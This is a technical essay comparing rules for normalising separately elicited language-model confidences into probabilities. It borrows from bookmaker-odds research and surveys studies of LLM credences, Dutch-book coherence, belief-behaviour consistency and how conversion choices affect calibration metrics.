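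The same blog, Matter of Stats, had earlier favoured the opposite conclusion. An older post derives a rule in which a team with a 10% chance carries nine times the percentage margin of a 90% favourite. This is equal subtraction again, because nine times the margin on a ninth of the probability is the same absolute amount. The blog's *Bookmaker Implicit Probabilities*, which examines the seasons from 2007 to 2012, describes this rule as empirically superior to the proportional one. Either the market changed or samples of a few thousand games are too small to give a stable answer.

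Draws are a clearer exception. Goto and colleagues compared the number of draws that each rule predicted with the number that occurred. Proportional rescaling was the only rule whose predictions were within sampling error for all five bookmakers. Of the four alternatives, the variant of Shin's rule predicted significantly too few draws for every bookmaker. The power rule and equal standard errors predicted too few for Bet365, Bet&Win and Interwetten, and the remaining alternative predicted too few only for Bet365.

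The likely reason is that a draw is priced like a longshot but doesn't carry a longshot's extra margin, so rules that cut every small number sharply cut draws too much. In Egidi and colleagues' comparison of the two rules on ten seasons of La Liga odds, the proportional rule also gave draws more probability than Shin's. If that explanation is right, the excess depends partly on the kind of outcome, and no rule that uses only the numbers can remove it correctly.

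Proportional rescaling got the number of draws right but still had the worst log loss, because it was less accurate about which team would win.

The bias also depends on where people bet. Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite-longshot bias in the Asian handicap market for the same 84,230 football matches. In this market, the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling bets. Margins are lower, and the main bookmakers accept bets from well-informed professionals, whom traditional bookmakers often restrict. The handicap also brings most bets closer to an even chance, which leaves fewer longshots that could show a bias. A study that Koning and Zijm cite found the reverse bias on a betting exchange, where bettors trade with one another and the excess is negligible.

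Researchers have also proposed rules for particular sports. Candila and Scognamillo's *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market* offers one designed to stay unbiased when a match has a heavy underdog. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar replied in a comment that the rule takes more effort without materially improving predictions. Refinements beyond proportional rescaling seem to add little.

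### Shin's formula without Shin's insiders

Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, argues against the economic model that might seem a reason to prefer Shin's rule. In that model, everyone except the insiders is certain that their pick will win and bets whatever the odds, whereas real bettors respond strongly to better odds. Calculating the insiders' share from the odds also requires assuming that the bookmaker makes no profit, so the formula attributes the whole margin to insiders. In an even contest whose inverse odds sum to 1.05, the formula gives an insider share of 5% even if there are no insiders.

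Real data fit this criticism. The estimated share of insiders closely tracks the overround, with a correlation of 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. The average overround runs from 4.8% in the English Premier League to 9.3% in Scotland's fourth division, and the estimated share of insiders from 2.4% to 4.7%. Inside information may be easier to get about obscure teams, but research costs and weaker competition would also raise margins there. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with what bookmakers report keeping. If 3.5% of football bettors always knew the winner, bettors as a whole would lose only 1.4% of their stakes. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% and 11.8% in two recent years in Britain and Ireland.

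Whelan offers a model that produces the favourite-longshot bias with no insiders. Bettors disagree about a team's chances, with beliefs spread evenly up to σ above and below the true probability p, and they bet only when the odds look worthwhile to them. Each bet costs the bookmaker a fraction μ to handle. For a contest with two outcomes, the odds that maximize profit have inverses of

q = √(p(p + σ) / (1 − μ))

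If a favourite has a true probability of 0.70, σ is 0.06 and μ is 0.02, the inverse odds are 0.737 and 0.332, which sum to 1.069. Proportional rescaling gives the favourite a probability of 0.689. Shin's rule gives 0.702, which is closer to the true value, but it also puts the share of money from insiders at 7%, when the true share is zero.

The formula works here because it has nearly the right form. In both models, q² is a mixture of p and p², which inflates small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Shin's rule can therefore convert odds well for reasons unrelated to insiders, and its success with odds is not evidence for any particular account of how a language model inflates its scores.

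Goto and colleagues also raise a weaker objection. They reason that a lower overround should mean fewer insiders and so less accurate odds, yet they found no significant correlation between overround and log loss. But in Shin's model the bookmaker already knows the true probabilities, so the odds can be accurate without insiders.

### What carries over to language models

The evidence from odds supports the idea that an excess tends to inflate unlikely outcomes by a larger factor than likely ones. Something similar may happen in a language model, because a score can't exceed one, so a strong favourite has little room to rise. Koning and Zijm also note that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones outside sport too, and models learn from what people write. But odds and model confidences differ greatly.

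Bookmakers' odds usually have a small excess. Vovk and Zhdanov found football overrounds of at most 15% in the vast majority of cases, and the averages in Whelan's data are 6.9% for football and 5.8% for tennis. Separate confidences can sum to 1.40, an excess of 40%, or to well over 2. When the excess is small, all the rules nearly agree, so researchers needed tens of thousands of matches to tell them apart. In the football example, the rules' probabilities for the home win range only from 0.630 to 0.649. A rule that fits a small excess may fail on a large one, as the equal standard errors rule does when it gives option D a negative probability.

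A bookmaker starts from a probability and deliberately adds a margin, taking account of what bettors will pay, but a model adds no such margin. If suggestibility causes the model's excess, the size of the excess should depend on how much information the model has about each claim and on how the prompt presents it, neither of which has a counterpart in how bookmakers set odds.

**The direction of the remaining error.** After proportional rescaling, bookmakers' odds need sharpening, with exponents above one, whereas many models' stated distributions need flattening, with fitted temperatures above one. In the running example, applying a temperature of 2 to the rescaled scores gives option A 0.45, while the power rule gives it 0.83. If the model is overconfident enough to need that temperature, proportional rescaling will beat the power rule in a test that uses outcomes, simply because it gives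 the favourite a lower probability. That result would look like evidence that the excess falls evenly, even though overconfidence caused it.

Nobody outside the firm sees a bookmaker's own probabilities. Matter of Stats explicitly makes the usual assumption that bookmakers are very well calibrated, so probabilities that match the results also match the bookmaker's beliefs. This assumption is reasonable for bookmakers but often fails for language models, so the rule that best predicts the correct answers may not be the one that best recovers the model's credences.

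The finding about draws may carry over to language models better than the rankings of the rules, because models also treat some kinds of option differently. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, found that even their largest model gave "none of the above" too little probability. A formula that uses only the score will adjust a 0.05 the same way whether it belongs to an implausible answer or to an option that the model habitually underrates.

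### A direct test on model confidences

Applying the rules to model confidences would give better evidence than bookmakers' odds. Wang and Stengel-Eskin showed that dividing by the total helps, but they tried no other formula. It is unclear whether anyone has run the inexpensive experiment of comparing Shin's rule, the power rule and the odds-ratio rule on a model's separate confidences.

The evaluator would take multiple-choice questions with a complete set of options, ask about each option in a separate query, and convert the same scores with each rule. The large excess makes the rules much easier to tell apart than they are with bookmakers' odds. If every question had the running example's scores and the power rule gave the correct probabilities, its log loss would be about 0.10 lower than proportional rescaling's, a difference nearly 80 times the widest gap in football. With 300 questions,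 that difference would be more than four standard errors.

To keep overconfidence from deciding the result, the evaluator can fit two numbers, a and b, on one half of the questions and test them on the other:

p ∝ q^(a + b(k − 1))

Here k is the exponent that the power rule would use for the question. It is 1.733 in the running example and grows with the excess. If a is 1, then b = 0 gives proportional rescaling and b = 1 gives the power rule. A model that is overconfident on every question would have a lower a, so b could still show whether questions with a larger excess need more sharpening. But b could be misleading if harder questions have larger totals, because models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. That would lower b for reasons unrelated to how the excess is spread over the options.

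The evaluator therefore also needs a test that doesn't use the answers. Each rule implies how the model inflates a credence, so it predicts the score the model should give to a combination of claims. For the running example, the evaluator could ask the model how likely the answer is to be "B or C", or "A or B". They could also take a second, unrelated question with the same four scores and ask how likely it is that both leading answers are right. The table gives each rule's predictions if its constants stay the same as for the original four scores.

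| Rule | "B or C" | "A or B" | Both leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Shin | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Odds ratio | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The proportional rule predicts 0.45 for "B or C" because inflating every score by the same factor makes the score for "B or C" the sum of the scores for B and C. For "A or B" it predicts 1.20, and Shin's formula also goes above one. No model can give such a score, so the inflation these two rules assume can't hold for every claim about this question. It could still hold for single answers, which are all that a rule has to convert. The proportional and power rules differ most clearly in the last column, where the power rule predicts 0.81, which is 0.90 × 0.90, as in Khutsishvili's argument about double bets.

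The number of options provides another check. *Field Size and Margins Across Markets* (Whelan, 2026) shows that the average overround in horse racing rises with the number of runners. Uneven inflation would produce this pattern in a model's scores too. If the model gave every option equal credence and inflated each by the running example's power rule, the scores would sum to 1.34 for two options, 1.80 for four and 2.65 for ten. Under the proportional rule, the total would stay the same unless the factor itself changed with the number of options.

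In these tests, a model asked about "B or C" sees two suggested answers instead of one, which may inflate its score more, and a model asked about two questions at once may multiply two probabilities instead of judging the combined claim. The evaluator should therefore use several kinds of combination, each in a fresh conversation, and vary the wording. If one rule predicted most of the scores across several models, that would be much better evidence for using it on model confidences than any ranking of rules based on football odds.

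## Whether there is a credence to recover

An evaluator can ask a model how likely the answer is to be "B or C" and compare the reply with the model's scores for B and C. This tests a conversion method only if a single set of credences produces all the model's replies, which some philosophers doubt. If no such set exists, proportional rescaling and the power rule are only two ways of adjusting the scores, and neither can be closer than the other to what the model believes.

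### Tokens and propositions

A language model's token probabilities measure how likely a word is to appear next in a text, not how strongly anyone believes a proposition. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise this as an objection to treating the probabilities as credences, then try to answer it.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, look for a principle that would connect a model's token probabilities to its credences. The simplest one equates a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked. This ignores other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens still gives too low a number, because some probability goes to words that don't answer the question. Dividing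 that sum by the total probability of affirmative and negative tokens corrects for this, and is essentially the P(True) score that many evaluators use. Keeling and Street reject this as well, because it discards words such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim.

The size of this problem depends on how much probability the model gives to hedges. If a model gives "Yes" 0.70, "probably" 0.12 and "No" 0.10, ignoring "probably" yields a credence of 0.875, and counting it as a report of 0.70 credence yields 0.85. But if the model gives "Yes" 0.30, "unlikely" 0.52 and "No" 0.10, ignoring "unlikely" yields 0.75, while counting it as a report of 0.20 credence yields 0.44. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by demanding a yes or a no, although Hofweber and colleagues point out that the demand changes the text the model is continuing.

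Keeling and Street also doubt the other ways of measuring credence. Answer frequencies depend on the temperature and on which tokens the sampling method excludes. Using a temperature of 1 and excluding nothing would remove that distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies follow the credences. They object to a stated confidence because it is one random draw from many possible replies, but that objection seems weak in practice. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put each question to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. When replies vary, averaging them helps.

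Dependence on wording is harder to dismiss. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask about the same proposition, but a model can give them different probabilities. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows why training on text can produce such differences. Imagine a corpus by two authors who write equally often in recognizable styles. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. If ρ measures how strongly the style reveals the author, a model that predicts the text perfectly gives the claim these probabilities:

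- (1 + ρ) / 2 after text in the first author's style
- (1 − ρ) / 2 after text in the second author's style

With ρ = 0.6, the two predictions of the text are 0.80 and 0.20. Both are correct, so neither more data nor a larger model would make them agree. The sceptic's best argument is that a perfect predictor of text may therefore have no single credence in the claim, only a different probability for each way of asking.

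The argument applies most directly to base models. Post-training could reward a model for giving the same answer however someone phrases the question, so experiments are needed to determine whether newer models' answers still depend on phrasing.

### Philosophers who allow credences under conditions

Hofweber and colleagues think that the token objection has an answer. They define the credence in a claim p by how the model would respond to "Is it the case that p?":

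credence(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Keeling and Street reject this ratio. The two papers disagree about how to treat hedged replies. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out "I am quite sure" and "it is doubtful" because such phrases are the model's comments on its own confidence. A good definition of credence should let an evaluator check whether those comments are accurate, which is impossible if the comments help to determine the credence. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help with a model that puts most of its probability on "unlikely", and it doesn't settle which of several equivalent questions to use. Hofweber and colleagues add that the definition covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that can lie.

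They also argue that base models generally have no beliefs, because a belief is defective whenever it is false, while a base model's internal state is defective only if it makes the model predict text badly. Training for truthfulness can give the internal states a new standard, so models trained this way may have beliefs.

This condition fits awkwardly with the evidence on calibration. The best-calibrated letter probabilities come from base models, which on this view have no credences, while the post-trained models that might have them are often overconfident.

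Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, dispute the inference from what training rewards to what a model does. They argue that evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth in some areas because it helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because it helps it predict text. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses to produce its output. A representation can meet these requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

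Keeling and Street accept that language models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports of confidence are weak evidence because it is trained to imitate people, who do have credences. Probes of a model's activations can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief and could even be something like a desire for certain claims to be true.

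Part of the dispute is about what "credence" means. Keeling and Street take evaluators to be talking about mental states that help cause behaviour. Many economists treat a credence as a number that summarizes a pattern of choices, whatever causes that pattern. On either reading, a recovered credence should meet three requirements that experiments can test: it should stay stable when the question is reworded, agree with the model's answers to related questions, and predict the model's choices when their outcomes depend on whether the claim is true.

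### Betting against a model's answers

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins money whatever happens. A test of a model's coherence treats each probability it states as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and lets an opponent buy or sell at those prices. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when the prices break the laws of probability.

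Take the scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for options A to D. The opponent sells a third of a ticket on each of A, B and C and collects 0.45. At most one of those options is right, so the opponent pays out at most 0.333 and keeps at least 0.117. In general, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most one. A negative stake is a ticket sold. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In the example, the change lowers A, B and C by 0.117 each and D to zero, which gives the same result as minimizing the squared distance.

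Any conversion to a proper distribution eliminates this profit, so the test can't rank conversions using the four scores alone. It becomes informative when the questions overlap. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 combinations of ranges in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 pairs of stock and date. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Betting a third of a unit on each of the three answers guarantees a profit of 0.011.

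The average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference. The models' accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In earlier work, Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked whether selected related forecasts, such as those for an event and its complement, were consistent by testing whether bets against them could guarantee a profit. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites their work among the evidence that larger models violate the laws of probability less often.

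Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks had large effects on gpt-oss-120b, the only model they tested this way. They added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The increases were largest when the person said their gut feeling was around 70% or expressed optimism. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent.

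Suppose a stray mention of 70% pulls every answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. Credences of 0.60 in an event and 0.40 in its complement become 0.61 and 0.43, which sum to 1.04. To bring the sum back to 1, proportional rescaling gives the event 0.587, and subtracting the same amount from both answers gives it 0.590. Neither result is the original 0.60, because neither rule adjusts for the source of the pull.

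The incoherence nearly vanished when gpt-oss-120b saw all 14 events in one query. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models can forecast more coherently when they reason across related events. But the model could have adjusted its answers by arithmetic, so this result doesn't establish that it has coherent credences when it answers a single question.

Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's answers, which may not correspond to its beliefs. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this matters in practice. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers within one format were close to coherent, but an opponent could win up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting differences between formats or between a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy then trained models against an opponent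 that looked for such bets. This reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but in half of the first runs the model settled on uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed that, but when a 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent, it was also almost certain of most of its answers.

Incoherence also doesn't settle whether a model has credences. Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, a model whose credences in a claim and its negation don't sum to one is irrational but still has both credences. People are incoherent too, and few conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

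### Hidden variables and the newest models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder kind of consistency. In one question, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model can see how often each source was right before. One of these sources is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Nobody tells the model which, so it has to infer this from the records. Its answers should obey the law of total probability:

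P(closes) = P(careful) · P(closes, if careful) + P(careless) · P(closes, if careless)

With the correct values, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate query and measured the gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the one calculated from its component probabilities. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from gaps that persist across wordings.

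| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The columns use different averages and different sets of questions, so values can be compared within a column but not across a row. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The average gaps of the two most coherent models are less than two percentage points. All seven models were nearly perfect when the question gave every number and required only a calculation. The worst results came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words, where Haiku's average gap was 0.80,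 enough to move a probability from 50% to 69%.

In the simpler check, by contrast, each model's probabilities for the possible states of the hidden variable summed to within 0.02 of one in the median case, even though the model gave them in separate queries. When the sum is this close to one, the choice of conversion hardly matters. For example, scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04 sum to 1.02, and proportional rescaling gives the leading option 0.686 while the power rule gives it 0.694. In the running example, where the scores sum to 1.40, the same two rules give 0.64 and 0.83.

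Scores from recent models can still need converting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often failed to sum to one, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured totals far above 100% on exam questions. The kind of question may explain much of the difference. Potash's prompts contain the evidence, so a model that reasons can work out each answer. An exam question often depends on what the model remembers, which leaves more room for suggestibility. The same seven models have not been tested on exam questions with each option asked about separately, so for now evaluators should check whether the total is close to one before choosing a rule.

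Rescaling also can't repair the failures that Potash found. Making the probabilities of the hidden states sum to one reduced the average gap between the direct answer and the assembled one by at most about a quarter, with the largest reduction in Claude Opus 5.5. The two answers can disagree even when each belongs to a coherent set of probabilities, and no conversion determines which of them is the model's credence. Accuracy is little help in choosing between them, because the assembled answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the gaps differed from question to question, and the small overall leanings went in opposite directions in different models.

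The gap is still useful as a warning. In every model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. More reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek used about 16,900.

### Probabilities read from inside the model

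Incoherent answers could come from coherent credences that the model reports badly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, apply a theory of this kind from psychology, in which every judgement starts from the same prior. A judge with a coherent credence θ draws N imaginary samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength β. The average answer is then

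answer = (N · θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 6 and β = 2, this is the earlier weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the credence and 40% on one half. The theory matched the pattern of errors in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on questions about weather and political events. But a rival theory, which attributes the errors to random noise in the samples, matched it too. Both theories assume that a coherent credence exists, so the fact that they match the errors is not good evidence that it does.

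Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for such a credence in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They used 1,728 questions about dice, each paired with a question about the opposite event. They trained a small network to compress the activations for a question into ten numbers and rebuild the activations from them. The network also had to produce the activations for the opposite event when the sign of the first number was flipped. The log-odds of an event and its opposite differ only in sign, so they treated the first number as log-odds and converted it into a probability. Training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones the model stated.

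The results on 480 new questions were:

| Method | Distance of the pair's total from 1 | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.137 | 0.729 | 0.093 |
| Stated, divided by the total | 0.002 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.733 | 0.101 |
| Simple probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.133 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones, but the training encouraged this. Dividing each stated pair by its total restored coherence at least as well, and the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. Their correlation with the stated probabilities was 0.90, so the method seems to find roughly what the model already outputs. The simple probe fitted the training questions perfectly but failed on new ones, so a close fit to known answers doesn't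 show that a probe has found a belief.

The study also doesn't show that the model uses the recovered number, as Herrmann and Levinstein require. Testing this would mean changing the number inside the model and seeing whether the answers change to match, which Zhu and colleagues leave for later. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* steered models toward a signal of accuracy, which may not be the same as a credence.

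### Predicting choices and bets

The two models' choices could distinguish them, even though outcome data cannot. Both state 0.90, but the honest model has a credence of 0.90 and the exaggerating model has a credence of 0.75. Suppose both are offered a bet that wins one point if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong, which is worth taking only at a credence above 0.80. If each model acts on its credence, the honest one will accept and the exaggerating one will refuse.

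Herrmann and Levinstein object that a bet can't reveal a model's credence, because nobody can pay the model and money may not matter to it. But a model can still be instructed to bet for points, and one that follows instructions will try to choose accordingly, whether or not the points matter to it. The experiment then measures belief and instruction-following together, so a mismatch could come from either.

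Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they put 16 questions to nine models in separate queries. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The decisions included equivalent instructions in different forms, for example:

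- act if the probability is above 20%;
- treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm;
- take a bet that wins four points or loses one.

They then asked whether one hidden number z for each case, the supposed credence, could account for all 16 answers. The model's chance of acting had to rise with z:

ln(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = a + b · ln(z / (1 − z)), with b > 0

The constants a and b are fixed for each question, so only z varies from case to case. This follows conditions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). The paper shows that if an agent roughly maximizes expected value and z is its belief, then z must contain all the relevant information behind the agent's choices, and the agent must act more often as z rises.

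For the most capable models, a z inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. They remained accurate for forms of instruction and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Letting z be two numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions, which fits the idea of a single degree of belief.

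A single stated probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers together, with more than 90% of their predictive power in the best models. This result is the strongest evidence so far for using stated probabilities as a measure of credence in capable models, and it counts against the sceptical view that such numbers are only imitations of how people talk.

Good prediction alone doesn't show that the stated numbers are on the right scale. If a model halved the log-odds of every credence before stating it, the ranking of its answers would be unchanged. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the stated probability at which each model became more likely to act than not. If a model is told to act above 20%, this switching point should be 20%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, the switching point was close to the instructed value and differed little between instructions that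 mentioned a threshold, costs or a bet. In weaker models, it often differed from the instructed value and was often higher for bets. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, a stated probability seems to need little conversion before it matches the model's decisions. But the study used instructed thresholds of only 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, so it doesn't show whether a stated 0.90 also guides choices as a credence of 0.90 would. Exaggeration matters most in that higher range on multiple-choice questions. Every case was also a yes-or-no question, so there was no set of rival options whose confidences could total more than 1 and need reducing. Extending the method to four options, with a separate confidence and bet for each, would test the conversion rules directly.

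Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues (2025) for the opposite conclusion, that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. The difference may partly reflect capability, since the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were inconsistent too. Stated confidence could also partly measure readiness to act, since Kumaran found that it tracks the choice to answer or abstain better than it tracks correctness. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the decisions contained relevant information missing from z and found little in the capable models.

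### Credences that change during reasoning

A model's credence may also depend on what it has just written. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Using answers that followed the same reasoning also generally improved predictions of a model's choices, sometimes by a lot.

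A model's credence is harder to identify when different chains of reasoning lead it to different probabilities, such as 0.60 and 0.85. Both numbers may be faithful reports, and both may predict what the model would do next, but no conversion of either can recover the other. To predict a particular reply, an evaluator should use the probability that follows that reply's reasoning. Describing the model in general requires sampling several chains and reporting how far their probabilities differ.

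## What the choice changes in calibration evaluations

An evaluator can measure calibration without knowing whether the model has credences, but the result depends on both the model and the method used to convert its scores into probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four options scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on each of 100 questions, and the option scored 0.90 is right on 70 of them. Any one conversion method gives all 100 answers the same confidence, so the expected calibration error is the gap between that confidence and 70%. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with a plus sign for overconfidence, and repeats the calculation for a model that is right on 82 questions.

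| Conversion | Probability of the first option | Gap if 70 are right | Gap if 82 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.900 | +20.0 | +8.0 |
| Proportional | 0.643 | −5.7 | −17.7 |
| Shin | 0.736 | +3.6 | −8.4 |
| Odds ratio | 0.776 | +7.6 | −4.4 |
| Power | 0.833 | +13.3 | +1.3 |

When the model gets 70 answers right, Shin's rule has the smallest gap of the four conversions and the power rule has the largest. With 82 right, the power rule has the smallest gap, and proportional rescaling has a larger gap than no conversion. The direction of the error also depends on the rule. With 70 right, the model is underconfident under proportional rescaling and overconfident under the other three conversions.

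The method with the smallest gap depends on the model's accuracy: proportional rescaling below about 69%, Shin's rule from there to 76%, the odds-ratio rule from 76% to 80%, the power rule from 80% to 87%, and the raw score above that. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4.6 points, so a different method could easily have the smallest gap in a second sample. The best method would also change if the model learned more about the subject but kept giving the same scores, even though those scores would be inflated in the same way as before.

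### Conversions that change the answer

Proportional rescaling and the Shin, power and odds-ratio rules each apply one increasing function to all the scores for a question. The highest-scoring option keeps the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change, and any change in calibration error comes only from the confidences. The same is true of temperature scaling.

Corrections for wording, length or answer letters adjust the options' scores by different amounts, which can change the answer. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.42, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.08, and its letter preferences are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Dividing by the preferences and rescaling gives 0.28, 0.41, 0.16 and 0.14, so the answer changes from A to B. Both accuracy and confidence may change, and readers can't tell which did if the evaluator publishes only the calibration error.

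Switching to another kind of score can also change the answer. The option that gets the highest confidence when each is scored separately is not always the one the model writes when asked directly, so evaluators need to say which of the two they graded.

A conversion can keep the order of the options within each question and still change the order of confidence across questions. A raw 0.90 from scores that total 1.40 becomes 0.64 under proportional rescaling, while a raw 0.80 from scores that total 1 stays at 0.80. This reverses the order of the two answers by confidence, so AUROC can rise or fall.

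*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that temperature scaling can't change AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidences. This holds for two options but can fail for four. For example, suppose the top option has probability 0.60 on one question, with the rest spread evenly over the other three, and 0.55 on another question, with the remaining 0.45 on a single option. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.41 and 0.53, which reverses their order.

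### Scoring the top answer or the whole distribution

The gaps in the first table depend only on the probability of the chosen answer. A score for the whole distribution also depends on how the conversion divides the remaining probability among the other options. Suppose the other three options are right in 18, 9 and 3 questions when the first is right in 70, and in 11, 5 and 2 when the first is right in 82. The Brier score here adds up the errors on all four options.

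| Conversion | Brier, 70 right | Log loss, 70 right | Brier, 82 right | Log loss, 82 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.473 | 0.888 | 0.358 | 0.710 |
| Shin | 0.471 | 0.900 | 0.326 | 0.664 |
| Odds ratio | 0.477 | 0.896 | 0.316 | 0.640 |
| Power | 0.493 | 0.955 | 0.313 | 0.648 |

With 70 of the 100 answers right, Shin's rule has the best Brier score as well as the smallest gap, but proportional rescaling has the best log loss. Shin's rule gives the last option a probability of only 0.009, so each of the three questions where that option is right adds 4.7 to the total log loss. The difference in log loss between the two rules is less than half its standard error, so 100 questions are too few to tell which is better on that measure. With 82 right, the power rule has the best Brier score and the odds-ratio rule has the best log loss.

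Some evaluators instead pool the options, treating each as its own yes-or-no forecast. In the example with 70 right, that makes 400 forecasts, and the calibration error of the raw scores falls from 0.20 to 0.10 because the large error on the favourite is averaged with the small errors on unlikely options. Pooling also makes the common comparison of average confidence with average accuracy useless. If the converted probabilities sum to one over four options, they average 0.25, which is also the share of options that are right, so the two averages are equal however overconfident the model is about its favourites.

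Scoring only the chosen answer has a different weakness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has an error of 100%. A Brier score on the chosen answer alone also gives the first model a perfect zero. Evaluations therefore need to report accuracy alongside either measure.

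### Bins, option counts and replies of exactly 1.0

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.68 and are right 58% of the time. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, so the calibration error is zero. If a conversion raises the confidence of the second half from 0.68 to 0.71, those answers move to the next bin and the error rises to 0.115.

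Several benchmarks use a root mean square (RMS) error, which squares the gap in each bin:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ)² )

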